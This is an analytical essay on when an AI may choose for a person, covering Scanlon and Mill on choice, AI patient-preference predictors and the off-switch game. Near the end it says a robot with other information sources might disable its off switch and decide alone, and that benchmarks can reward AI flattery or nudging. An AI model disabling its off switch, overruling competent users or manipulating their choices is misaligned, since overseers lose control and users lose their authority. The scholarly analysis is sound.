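The most obvious reason to value a person's choice is that it predicts what will please them. Scanlon likes to order his own food because he usually knows what he will enjoy. But the value of his choice depends on the conditions, such as whether he is drunk, and on how good the alternatives are. At an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may get a better meal if one of them orders. This reason for letting people choose weakens as an AI gets better at predicting what they will like. Once the AI predicts this better than they do, the same reason favors letting the AI choose.

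People also choose in order to express themselves, as with the anniversary present. Scanlon wants to pick the pictures for his walls even though an art expert might do it better, because he wants them to reflect his own taste. He feels this even more strongly about his career and where he works. If a perfect predictor hung the pictures he would have hung, the room would still match his taste, but it wouldn't show that he had taken any trouble over it, and it couldn't be the product of his own judgment.

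The remaining reason to choose for oneself is to keep one's standing as a competent person. Where adults normally decide something for themselves, someone who isn't allowed to decide it seems less than competent. Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, gives the example of teenagers whose mothers insist on picking their clothes. This is humiliating even if the mothers have good taste, and may be more so if their taste is better than the teenagers'. Accurate prediction therefore isn't enough to remove this reason, but a change in custom could. If nearly everyone let software pick their insurance, no one would seem less competent for doing so.

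All three can count against having a choice. Scanlon mentions the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a camp guard makes a mother decide which of her children will live. It would have been better for her if the guard had decided, because then nobody could take the outcome as a sign that she loved one child more.

In the earlier lecture, Scanlon uses these reasons to explain when a law that restricts people for their own good is likely to seem justified. The choice must risk a very serious loss, and people must be bad at avoiding that loss under the circumstances. The law must limit their self-expression only a little. The tendency to choose wrongly must also be so common that the law doesn't treat any particular group as inferior. Scanlon thinks a seatbelt law meets these conditions fairly well, though he notes that some people mind it a great deal.

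An AI that took job B for Ana would fail at least two of them. A career is among the most expressive choices people make, and the AI would be overruling Ana because of a judgment it had made about her specifically. A seatbelt law insults nobody because it applies to everyone. Personalization makes an AI better at predicting, but it also makes it more insulting to be overruled by that AI.

### A will that settles the matter

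The discussion so far treats choosing as good or bad for the person, so a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it. Another view is that a person's authority over their own life doesn't rest on what they gain from it.

The best-known statement of this idea is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill writes that if someone has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, their own way of arranging their life is the best, "not because it is the best in itself ...". One could read this as a claim that a life is better for being one's own, which would be close to Scanlon's point about expression. But the passage also suggests that pointing to a better arrangement does not by itself give a reason to impose it.

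In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Groll distinguishes two ways of taking someone's will seriously. One is to treat it as one consideration among several, including as evidence of what would be good for them. It may usually outweigh the others. The other way is to treat it as settling what to do, so that the person's own good no longer counts against it.

Letting a person decide and using her wishes as evidence can lead to the same action, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that job B would suit Ana better than job A. It then learns that she wants job A, lowers its estimate to 45% and accepts job A for her. She gets the job she wants, but only because her wish changed the assistant's estimate of which job would suit her. A better-informed assistant might start at 95%. Evidence of the same strength would lower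 its estimate only to 91%, and it would accept job B. Both assistants treat Ana's wishes as evidence instead of letting her decide, and the more an assistant already knows, the less difference her wishes make.

If Ana's will settles the matter, both assistants should accept job A, whatever their estimates. They can still tell her what they think, which she may want to know before she decides. In Milli and colleagues' model, by contrast, the human's orders are only evidence about her values, so the best robot obeys less as it learns more. OpenAI's rule against treating a predicted decision as one the user has already made is closer to Groll's second way.

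### Ruinous choices

The strongest objection is that this view protects even choices that ruin people. Suppose Ana is about to put her life savings into a business that the assistant is nearly certain will fail. If her authority doesn't depend on choosing well, no loss seems large enough to justify stopping her. To respect her will, the assistant would have to help her, or at least not interfere.

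The view needs replies that would still work if the assistant were right. The possibility that the assistant is wrong is often a good reason for caution, but if Ana's authority depended on it, that authority would disappear as the assistant improved.

Many people who make ruinous choices don't intend the ruin. Mill says that if someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If Ana thinks the business is profitable because she misread its accounts, the assistant serves her will by stopping the payment until she has seen the right figures. This argument covers only misunderstandings, so once she understands the figures, the assistant can't keep stopping her on the same grounds.

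The view also applies only to people able to decide. Mill excludes children, and few people would say that a delirious patient's refusal of treatment settles the matter. The test of competence has to concern how the person decides, for instance whether they can understand and weigh the facts. If a bad enough choice were itself proof of incompetence, the person's authority would depend on choosing well.

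Scanlon's 2013 paper suggests a further reply. He argues that people are responsible for an outcome mainly because they had the choice under good enough conditions, and that higher stakes call for better conditions. A gym may give away the shoes in a locker after one notice, even if the owner forgot about them. But nobody may be made to give up half their lifetime income because they clicked "Agree" on a page they hadn't read. So the assistant could owe Ana a clear warning, a delay and an explicit confirmation before it sent her savings, and none of these would take the decision from her.

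On a more moderate version of the view, Ana's will settles ordinary matters, but not ones where the loss would be catastrophic. This handles the worst cases, but it makes her welfare count again, and someone has to decide where the limit lies. It still differs from weighing everything, because below the limit an assistant gains no right to decide even if it would choose much better than she would. Mill sets a different kind of limit. He would not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because that person would be using his freedom to give it up for good. By the same reasoning, Ana could hand her assistant any number of decisions, as long as she could take them back.

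These replies don't cover a competent adult who understands the warnings and still goes ahead with something that will leave her much worse off but won't ruin her. Defenders of the view have to accept that outcome. They can agree with the assistant about how badly things will go, and that she will regret her choice, and still deny that this gives the assistant the right to decide. Critics think the principle doesn't justify letting people come to that much harm. Better prediction won't settle the dispute, because both sides can accept the same forecast.

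## Medical decisions for patients who cannot speak for themselves

Suppose Ana's father has a severe stroke and can no longer understand questions about his care. His doctors need to know whether to restart his heart if it stops. Such cases are common. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when key medical decisions came up.

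Medical ethics has a widely accepted order of standards for these decisions:

1. Follow the instructions the patient gave while they could still decide, ideally in a written advance directive or a planning conversation with their doctors.
2. If there are no instructions, make the decision the patient would have made, judging by their values, earlier choices and remarks. This is called substituted judgment, and the person who makes it, usually a relative, is the surrogate.
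3. If nobody knows enough about the patient's values, or the patient has never been able to decide, choose what would benefit them most. This best-interests standard relies on what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances.

If Ana's father wrote that he didn't want resuscitation after a severe stroke, his doctors should follow that. If he wrote nothing but often said he would hate to live without being able to talk, Ana should work out what he would have decided. If the patient were a stranger without papers or relatives, the doctors would weigh his chance of recovery against the suffering treatment would cause.

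Substituted judgment resembles predicted choice, except that the patient never makes the choice. The best-interests standard is a kind of welfare measure. Following a patient's earlier instructions is a way to preserve the patient's authority after they can no longer exercise it, not a benchmark.

### Why instructions come first

Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for putting instructions above substituted judgment. Instructions are better evidence, because the patient formed and expressed the preference, whereas a surrogate or an AI has to infer it. Instructions are also decisions. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who say that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Similarly, a will that leaves a house to a niece may show that the owner was fond of her, but it also gives her the house.

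If a directive is a decision that settles the matter, in Groll's sense, then a predictor's accuracy is irrelevant when the directive is valid and covers the patient's situation.

Substituted judgment comes before the best-interests standard because it respects the patient's autonomy, while the best-interests standard is based on the duty to do good. A second, practical reason is that medicine often has no single best option, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. One treatment may offer a longer life and another a more comfortable one, so the better choice depends on how the patient would weigh the two.

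Many patients leave no instructions, or leave ones that are too vague or don't fit the situation. Someone then has to work out what the patient would have wanted, and researchers have been trying to do this with AI.

### Competing with a relative

When Ana chooses her own job, she always scores 100% on predicted choice, so an AI can't beat her. When she chooses for her father, she is making a prediction too, and it can be wrong. The gain from using an AI instead is

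AI's match rate − surrogate's match rate

If the AI matches 70.6% of patients' choices and surrogates match 68%, which are typical figures from separate studies, using the AI instead of surrogates improves accuracy by 2.6 points. For patients who could decide for themselves, using the same AI would lower accuracy by 29.4 points, because their own choices are the benchmark.

An AI that predicts patients' wishes better than relatives do is worth consulting when a patient can't decide, but its accuracy gives doctors no reason to overrule a patient who is able to decide.

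### How often surrogates are right

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes the review of 16 studies that provides the usual estimate of surrogates' accuracy. The studies used a total of 151 hypothetical scenarios with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake, and doctors must know whether to try to revive them if their heart stops. Patients said what they would want, and surrogates, asked separately, guessed the patients' answers correctly about 68% of the time.

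Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than either. A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median accuracy of 71% in studies of scenarios involving dementia and similar conditions, but the results ranged from 33% to 100%, so a surrogate's accuracy depends on the questions asked.

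Researchers disagree about whether discussing a patient's wishes makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues report that it didn't. But Vilpert, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness of Partner Preferences for End-of-Life Aspects and Treatments*, found that older Swiss people predicted their partners' wishes better if their partners had discussed those wishes with them. The conversations may have helped, or couples who have them may already know each other well.

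Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a simple rule built from surveys of what most Americans want. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterward. In the scenarios it could handle, the rule was about as accurate (78.5%) as people who knew the patient (78.4%). Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

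### How often AI is right

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) describes the first patient preference predictor that uses machine learning. The researchers used data from 1,811 people in a Swiss survey of older adults to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was correct 70.6% of the time.

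In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, on 50 simulated patients. They generated these patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each simulated patient chose between pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. GPT-4 saw 28 of each patient's choices and predicted another 20.

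| Who or what made the prediction | What counted as the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates in 16 studies | The patient's answer about a hypothetical scenario | 68% |
| Partners in Vilpert and colleagues' survey | The other partner's stated wishes on three treatments | 62% |
| Shalowitz and colleagues' rule | The patient's answer about an easier hypothetical scenario | 78.5% |
| Starke and colleagues' models | The person's stated wish about resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
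| GPT-4 | A simulated patient's choice of treatment | 70.5% and 69.9% in two experiments |

Thiha and colleagues reported a higher figure, 81.7%, in August 2026. They studied only 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, so a few unusual patients could have changed the result substantially.

A program that always answered "resuscitate" would have been only five or six percentage points less accurate than the best of Starke and colleagues' models. In a 2019–2020 round of the same Swiss survey, 65.2% of people aged 58 and over said they would want resuscitation, so the program would have been right about 65% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ somewhat.

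The same program would also have resuscitated everyone who didn't want it. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between reviving someone who would have refused and letting someone die who wanted to live. Patients and families may think one of these errors is much worse than the other, so anyone judging a predictor needs to know how often it makes each.

GPT-4's result may also depend on how alike the simulated patients were. In a later abstract, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, the same team describes accuracy of around 70% as a result for people with similar preferences, and says it is unclear whether language models can predict the choices of people whose preferences differ. Digital twins had the same weakness in Peng and colleagues' tests. This weakness matters more in medicine, because relatives are most likely to need help when a patient's wishes are unusual.

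### Correct predictions of mistaken wishes

Nearly all of these studies treated as the right answer what a person had said about an imaginary emergency while well enough to answer questions. Some of those answers rested on false beliefs. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) asked the Swiss participants how likely a 70-year-old is to leave hospital alive after receiving CPR outside a hospital. The true figure is below 8%, but only 9.3% of participants picked the lowest range, 0 to 25%. Those who picked it were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR for themselves than similar people who didn't.

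That difference alone doesn't show that the facts would change people's minds, but Meier and colleagues also cite experiments in which most patients declined after doctors or researchers told them the odds. The survey may also have exaggerated support for resuscitation because it didn't mention comfort care as an alternative.

Suppose Ana's father said yes in such a survey because he thought most people survive. A model that predicts his answer is correct if the standard is predicted choice, but it may have made the wrong decision if the standard is his idealized preferences. Ana might make the same mistake if she remembers what he said but not why he said it.

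In a post on a BMJ blog, a team that tried to build a resuscitation predictor describe wondering early on whether to predict the instruction on a patient's file or the one the patient would have wanted there. The philosopher Ben Schwan raised a similar question about Earp and colleagues' proposal, asking whether a predictor should name the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits their values.

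Earp and colleagues chose the patient's values as the predictor's target. For example, they don't think doctors should withhold intravenous drugs from an unconscious patient who would have refused them because of a morbid fear of needles. This seems sensible, but it means the predictor must estimate something like idealized preferences instead of the patient's choice, and it needs a model of the patient's mistakes to tell a fear from a value. The accuracy figures don't measure that ability, because a prediction counts as right when it matches what people said.

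Better tests are hard to design because some patients die, and the illness may have changed the minds of those who recover. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with the wishes of people who are about to lose capacity, and asking them again if they recover. They accept that this wouldn't remove the uncertainty, but argue that the same uncertainty affects relatives' judgments just as much.

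### A model trained on the patient's own words

Annette Rid and David Wendler, two of Earp's co-authors, proposed an earlier predictor in 2014. It would use large surveys to estimate what people who share the patient's age, sex, religion and other traits usually want. Critics thought this was the wrong kind of evidence, even if the predictions were accurate. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin compares using it to sentencing an offender partly by how often people of the same race reoffend.

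Earp and colleagues responded with a personalized version. They would further train a language model on the patient's emails, posts and health records, then ask it what the patient would want. They were still working on a prototype when they published their reply to critics. One member of the group owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc.

Sharadin doubts that this would work. Language models learn to predict the next piece of a text, and he sees no reason why that should make them good at predicting medical wishes. Climate models also make predictions, but no amount of data would enable them to predict what a patient wants. He adds that a language model's answer can change with the politeness or punctuation of the question, so doctors might not know which answer to treat as its prediction.

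Earp and colleagues reply that developers can test many wordings and combine the results, that people are also swayed by how a question is worded, and that only experiments can settle the matter. The climate comparison seems too strong, since people's writing, unlike barometer readings, can describe what they want. But there is little evidence that personal writing helps. Starke and colleagues' models learned from survey answers, and in Di Cursi and colleagues' tests, Facebook posts didn't consistently improve predictions of people's personalities.

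Earp and colleagues also rely on the AI copies that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews. They say that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates manage. However, the 85% is measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers when retested, whereas the surrogates' 68% is a plain match rate. If people repeated their own answers 80% of the time, a score of 85% would mean a match rate of 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, the same as the surrogates'.

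Sharadin's moral objection would apply even to an accurate predictor. A system rewarded only for accuracy can improve its score by making people's preferences easier to predict, as recommendation systems may do when they draw viewers toward more extreme videos. It is hard to see how this could happen to someone already unconscious, but it could happen earlier, when people prepare advance directives. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a predictor could draft these for people to approve or edit. Someone who signs a plausible draft without much thought may be adopting a preference the system induced, and the signature would give that preference the force of an instruction.

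Sharadin would rather get more people to write their own directives, for example by requiring one for publicly subsidized care outside emergencies. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have had little success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes patients more likely to receive the care they want. Funer and Hempeler accept that the record is mixed but conclude that people need better planning tools, and that AI could help with these. The two approaches can coexist, since even a successful campaign would miss some patients.

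### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a predictor of this kind fails whatever the patient has written:

1. The predictor is supposed to be accurate and to base its answer on the patient's own values.
2. If the patient's messages show what they wanted, the family can read them. The predictor adds nothing, and it hides when the patient wrote each message, to whom, and whether they were joking.
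3. If the messages don't show it, the model falls back on patterns in its general training data. It might guess that someone would refuse life support because they order Chinese food and watch horror films.
4. Such a guess may be right, but it relies on what other people want, which is the fault that personalizing the predictor was meant to fix.
5. The family can't tell which kind of answer they have received, because nobody can reliably trace a model's answer back to particular messages.

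Her example of mixed evidence is a woman called Alice, whose church taught that withdrawing life support was a sin. Alice often repeated this to her family. Shortly before a car crash, she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt this teaching. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the view she had expressed most often.

Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the patient's messages. Her "Patient Preference Retriever" would show the family quotations for and against a treatment, with dates and sources, and leave the decision to them and the doctors. She admits that this could expose secrets, such as an affair, and that it might leave a family with conflicting evidence and no answer.

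Her argument is convincing when a patient has clearly stated a wish, but weaker when the evidence is scattered. Suppose Ana's father never mentioned resuscitation, but turned down two operations, complained about how long a friend took to die, and often said he wanted to see his grandchildren grow up. A search could find all of this, but someone would still have to combine it into a judgment. Surrogates already make such judgments and are wrong about a third of the time, and a model might do better.

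Marchegiani accepts in a note that this is an empirical question. She thinks researchers should compare predictors with her search tool as well as with unaided relatives, and that a predictor would have to be significantly more accurate to make up for being harder to check. This seems a fair test, but nobody appears to have done it.

Earp and colleagues suggest that a model could explain its predictions, for instance by citing an email in which a patient said he would never want to live the way a friend's father did after a stroke. A family could check whether the email exists. They couldn't be sure the model based its prediction on it, but that may not matter much to them if the email is genuine and relevant.

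### Using predictions for best interests

Marco Annoni, a bioethicist, denies that predictors respect autonomy at all. In his view, patients exercise autonomy by taking part in a decision, so giving them the treatment they would have chosen isn't enough. The preference has to come from some act of self-determination, such as signing a directive. Earp and colleagues agree that autonomy is more than getting what one prefers, but they think respect for it comes in degrees. In their view, a decision that draws on a patient's past writing and behavior respects autonomy more than one that ignores them, even if it does so less than following the patient's instructions would.

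Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, try to avoid this dispute by using predictions at the last step in the order, when doctors decide what is in a patient's best interests. They argue that data about other people could help with that decision even if it could never justify a substituted judgment. They point out that doctors in intensive care often have to make best-interests decisions, and they think the data could make those decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent.

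The proposal fits the best-interests standard, which already asks what a reasonable person would prefer. If 90% of people in a similar condition would refuse a treatment, that is relevant even when doctors know nothing else about the patient. But doctors who used the prediction this way could no longer describe it as the patient's own choice. They would also need evidence that using it benefits patients, in addition to evidence that it is accurate.

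The description could affect whose decision prevails. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that courts put substituted judgment above best interests, so clinicians might feel bound by an AI's prediction of what the patient would have chosen. If Ana disagreed with the AI, she might have to justify herself to the doctors, even though the AI could be wrong nearly as often as she is.

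Rid and Wendler considered three roles for a predictor. It could inform the discussion, decide unless the surrogate objects, or decide unless there is a compelling reason to think it is wrong about the patient. Earp and colleagues now favor using it as an optional source of information, with families and doctors still responsible for the decision. They hope it would also relieve relatives, who often feel guilty and doubt their decisions long afterward, but accept that a prediction the family disagrees with could add to the stress. *Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that hospitals had still not adopted any such tool 18 years after the first proposal, so nobody has much experience of this.

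How much weight a prediction should have also depends on whether patients care more about which treatment they get or about who decides. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people say in an advance directive whether they would want a relative or a predictor to decide for them. Ana's father might prefer her judgment even if he knew that a model would predict his wishes more accurately. If he had written that down, his doctors should follow it as an instruction.

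## How the benchmark sets the cost of human authority

When Ana chooses her own job, nobody has to guess what she would have decided, but whether an AI would choose better still depends on the benchmark. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she will take job A and a 20% chance that she will take job B. The assistant would take job B for her. With some invented scores for the two jobs, the cost of human authority comes out like this:

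| Benchmark | Job A | Job B | AI's expected score | Ana's expected score | Cost of human authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted choice | 1 if she picks it | 1 if she picks it | 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| Reported satisfaction (out of 10) | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.40 | 7.08 | +0.32 |
| Idealized preferences | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.44 | +0.16 |
| Welfare index (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.660 | 0.692 | −0.032 |
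| Satisfaction, plus 0.5 if she chose | 7.5 if she chose it, otherwise 7.0 | 7.9 if she chose it, otherwise 7.4 | 7.40 | 7.58 | −0.18 |

For idealized preferences, a job's score is the share of plausible idealized Anas who would prefer it. On every benchmark except predicted choice, Ana's expected score is the average of the two jobs' scores, weighted by her chance of taking each. For satisfaction, that is 0.8 × 7.0 + 0.2 × 7.4, or 7.08.

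Letting Ana decide is worse on two of these benchmarks and better on the other three, although Ana, the assistant and the jobs are the same in every row.

For satisfaction, idealized preferences and the welfare index, the cost is

0.8 × (score of job B − score of job A)

The 0.8 is the chance that Ana and the assistant disagree. It affects the size of the cost but not its sign, which depends only on which job the benchmark favors. If Ana became certain about job A, the cost measured by satisfaction would rise from 0.32 to 0.40. So even if we learned more about how Ana makes decisions, we wouldn't know whether she would do better to hand this one over.

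The result in the last row depends on how much Ana values having chosen for herself. If she valued it at 0.32 points, the cost would be zero. Her ratings of the jobs don't help determine this value. In the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, people sometimes preferred not to be the one who chose.

### An AI that maximizes the benchmark

In the table, the assistant picks job B whatever the benchmark. Suppose instead that its developers build it to pick the option with the highest expected score on the benchmark, and that it does this perfectly. If a* is that option, then for every option x that Ana could take,

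E[B(a*)] ≥ E[B(x)]

Her pick is always one of those options, so she can't do better on average. An assistant that maximized satisfaction or idealized preferences would still pick job B, with the same results as before. One that maximized the welfare index would switch to job A and score 0.700, compared with her 0.692. The cost of human authority on that index would change from −0.032 to +0.008, even though nobody has learned anything new about Ana or the jobs.

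So it is true by construction that such an AI chooses better than people. Building an AI that comes close to maximizing a benchmark can still be hard, and showing that one does so is an achievement. But this achievement can't show that the benchmark was the right one for Ana.

The inequality also requires the AI to know everything relevant that Ana knows. An assistant that knew only her 80% chance of taking job A would maximize predicted choice by picking job A, and would score 0.80 against her 1.00 because she knows what she is about to do. The assistant can also score lower than Ana on satisfaction if she saw the manager at job B shout at someone during her interview and never mentioned it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar point: a robot that knows exactly what a human values, but lacks some key fact that the human has, may choose something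 the human knows to be disastrous.

Even an AI with all the facts can score lower than the person if the benchmark counts who chose. In the last row of the table, Ana scores at most 7.4 if the AI chooses for her and can expect 7.58 if she chooses for herself. But she would score 7.9 if the AI talked her into choosing job B. A benchmark that rewards people for making their own choices therefore also rewards an AI for influencing those choices.

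### What happens when the benchmark is slightly wrong

Suppose that V is what really matters for Ana, and that the benchmark B captures it imperfectly. If e is the error, defined as V − B, then the real gain from letting the AI choose is

V(a) − V(h) = [B(a) − B(h)] + [e(a) − e(h)]

This extends the formula for omitted payoffs to cover any error in the benchmark. The first bracket is the measured gain, and the second is the correction. On satisfaction, the measured gain is 0.32, so the result would reverse if Ana's ratings undervalued job A relative to job B by more than 0.4 points.

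The benchmark's errors tend to favor the AI's choice over the person's, so they don't cancel out over many decisions. An AI that maximizes the benchmark picks the option with the highest score. An option can score highest because it is very good or because the benchmark overrates it, and usually both are partly true. An overrated option has a low e, so the stronger the selection, the lower the chosen option's e tends to be.

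A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that V and e vary independently between options, that both follow a bell curve around zero, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the winning option's score is then error:

| Number of options | Benchmark score of the winner | Its real value | Its error, e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | −1.09 |
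| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −2.29 |

If a person always picks the best of the ten options by real value, the real value of their choices averages 1.54. Their benchmark score also averages 1.54, because the benchmark's errors don't influence what they choose. The AI appears to be ahead by 0.64 but is really behind by 0.45, so a person who never makes a mistake can appear to need help.

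Real people make mistakes, and the model doesn't show that they usually choose better than an AI. A person who picked at random from the ten options would average zero, so the AI would be better by 1.09, half of what the benchmark indicated. In this model, adding options always helps the person, because the winner's real value keeps rising. That value could stop rising, or fall, if the AI found ways to raise the score without helping the person, as an adviser can raise satisfaction ratings through flattery.

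The argument also assumes that V exists. Someone who thinks that only life satisfaction matters will say that e is zero for any accurate measure of it, and nobody can refute this by measuring e, since that would require an agreed measure of V. Critics of a benchmark have to identify something specific that it omits or overrates and explain why it matters to the person.

### How much each benchmark settles in advance

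Of the standards, predicted choice and Bernheim and Rangel's criterion leave the least to evidence. Anyone who adopts either one has already ruled out the possibility that an AI could choose better than the person.

Idealized preferences settle the question almost as firmly, but in the AI's favor. They are what Ana would want if her judgment were free of errors, so her actual choice can at best match them, and an AI that knew them could never do worse than the real Ana. Whether a particular AI knows them is in principle an open question, but in practice the AI that recommends job B may also be the one that worked out what the idealized Ana wants, in which case it is judging its recommendation by its own estimate.

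The result also depends on which idealizations count as plausible. If a share q of them favor job B, the cost of Ana's authority is 0.8 × (2q − 1), which is positive whenever q is more than half. Suppose there are ten idealizations and six favor job B, so the cost is +0.16. People who agree on all the facts about the jobs can still get different results. A skeptic who rejects three of those six as brainwashing is left with three out of seven, and the cost falls to about −0.11. An enthusiast who instead rejects three of the four that favor job A gets about +0.57.

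Reported satisfaction and welfare measures leave much more to the evidence. Neither the definition of well-being nor the design of Luettgau and colleagues' trial guaranteed that AI advice would fail to improve it, and Levitt's coin tosses could have shown that people were happier if they left things as they were. The definitions still matter, though. Researchers have to decide when to ask people how satisfied they are, and with what. An index needs weights. Suppose, for example, that Ana's welfare index gives equal weight to health and income:

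| | Health | Income | Index with equal weights | Index with 60% on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.680 |
| Job B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.688 |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from health to income makes job B the better one. A researcher could defend either set of weights, so one who had already seen the scores could pick the set that gave the answer they preferred. Fixing the weights before seeing the scores, ideally by asking Ana, guards against this.

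If a benchmark adds value when the person makes the choice herself, the size of that bonus determines whether an AI can ever choose better. It never can if the bonus is larger than the biggest possible difference between options. People who believe that Ana's authority doesn't rest on choosing well should avoid expressing their view as a bonus, because their view doesn't depend on how the jobs score.

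### Cases where the benchmarks agree

The choice of benchmark does not always decide the result, because in some cases every reasonable benchmark gives the same answer. Suppose the assistant misreads an advertisement and picks job C for Ana, which pays less than job A, is farther from her family and would make her miserable. The assistant has done worse than Ana on every benchmark, including predicted choice.

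An AI can't choose better than a person when the benchmark is the person's own predicted choice, but it can by the other benchmarks. An AI that picked the cheaper of two otherwise identical health plans would have done better than most of the employees in Bhargava and colleagues' study on both money and informed preferences. The researchers didn't compare people's satisfaction with the two plans, but it is hard to see why anyone would be happier paying more for the same coverage. Someone might value picking their own plan, though probably not as much as the money they would save.

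These cases show that the benchmark doesn't settle everything. They also suggest a way to test any claim that an AI chooses better for someone, which is to check whether the claim survives a change of benchmark. When the AI's choice scores higher than the person's on every benchmark in a set, it also scores higher on any weighted total of them:

w₁[B₁(a) − B₁(h)] + w₂[B₂(a) − B₂(h)] + … > 0

This holds for all positive weights, including those that convert one unit into another, so people can agree on the result even if they disagree about how much money matters compared with satisfaction. Ana's case fails the test because job B is better on satisfaction and idealized preferences, but job A is better on the welfare index.

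The test needs some rules to be useful:

- It should leave out any benchmark whose definition already fixes the answer. Predicted choice would otherwise veto every AI.
- It should include only standards that Ana could recognize as hers, or else anyone could break the agreement by inventing a strange one.
- The benchmarks should have different weaknesses. Two satisfaction surveys, a month apart, may agree only because the same persuasive adviser influenced both.
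- At least one should be a measure that the developers didn't train the AI to maximize, because scores on the others may be high for the reason given above, that the AI has found options they overrate.

Passing the test is still not proof, because the benchmarks can all be wrong in the same direction if they all omit something, such as the effect on Ana's religious life.

A more serious objection is that the test will often give no answer where people most want one. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, students were much less likely to choose the option they expected to make them happier when choosing between careers than between pieces of fruit. If people's choices reflect other things they value besides happiness, benchmarks should conflict more often about careers than about fruit. I don't think this counts against the test. If Ana's benchmarks conflict, no one has shown the assistant's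 choice to be better, and it would be misleading to report only the benchmark that favors it. But someone still has to choose between the jobs, and the test doesn't settle who that should be.

### What formal models of deference take as given

Researchers have used mathematical models to study when a machine should defer to a person. These models give precise answers, but they start from a fixed standard of what is good for the person.

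In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, a robot has a plan but doesn't know the plan's value to a human, U. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. If the human always allows plans with a positive U and stops the rest, the robot never loses by asking, and it gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

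As a simplified example, suppose the human sometimes makes mistakes, and the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the plan is worth +1 and a 10% chance that it is worth −1.

- Acting without asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.80.
- Asking a human who never errs is worth 0.90, because she stops the plan when it is bad.
- Asking a human who errs 30% of the time is worth 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.60.

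In this example, asking helps only if the human errs less than 10% of the time, the robot's own chance of being wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err more often when less is at stake, but the conclusion is similar. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If the robot is certain of U, it has reason to defer only to a human who never errs.

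All of this requires U to have a definite value before anyone decides. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by adding a first move in which nature sets the value of the robot's action. For Ana, the value of taking job B instead of job A is +0.4 on satisfaction and −0.04 on the welfare index, so refusing job B is a mistake if measured by satisfaction but correct if measured by the welfare index. A robot that defers according to how often she errs would need to know which standard to use, and the model can't be used to determine that.

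Designers also can't avoid the problem by making the robot very unsure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is more willing to defer but less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision at the switch. A robot with other sources, such as an assistant with years of Ana's messages, might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

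Milli and colleagues' model of obedience also assumes a fixed set of values. Its robot never follows an order that would be wrong under every set of values the robot can represent. Refusing is sensible if the person has picked a needlessly expensive health plan, but a mistake if she cares about something the robot can't represent. Milli and colleagues found that giving the robot irrelevant features does much less harm than leaving out relevant ones. A robot with irrelevant features obeys more than it needs to at first, but still learns to do better than one that always obeys.

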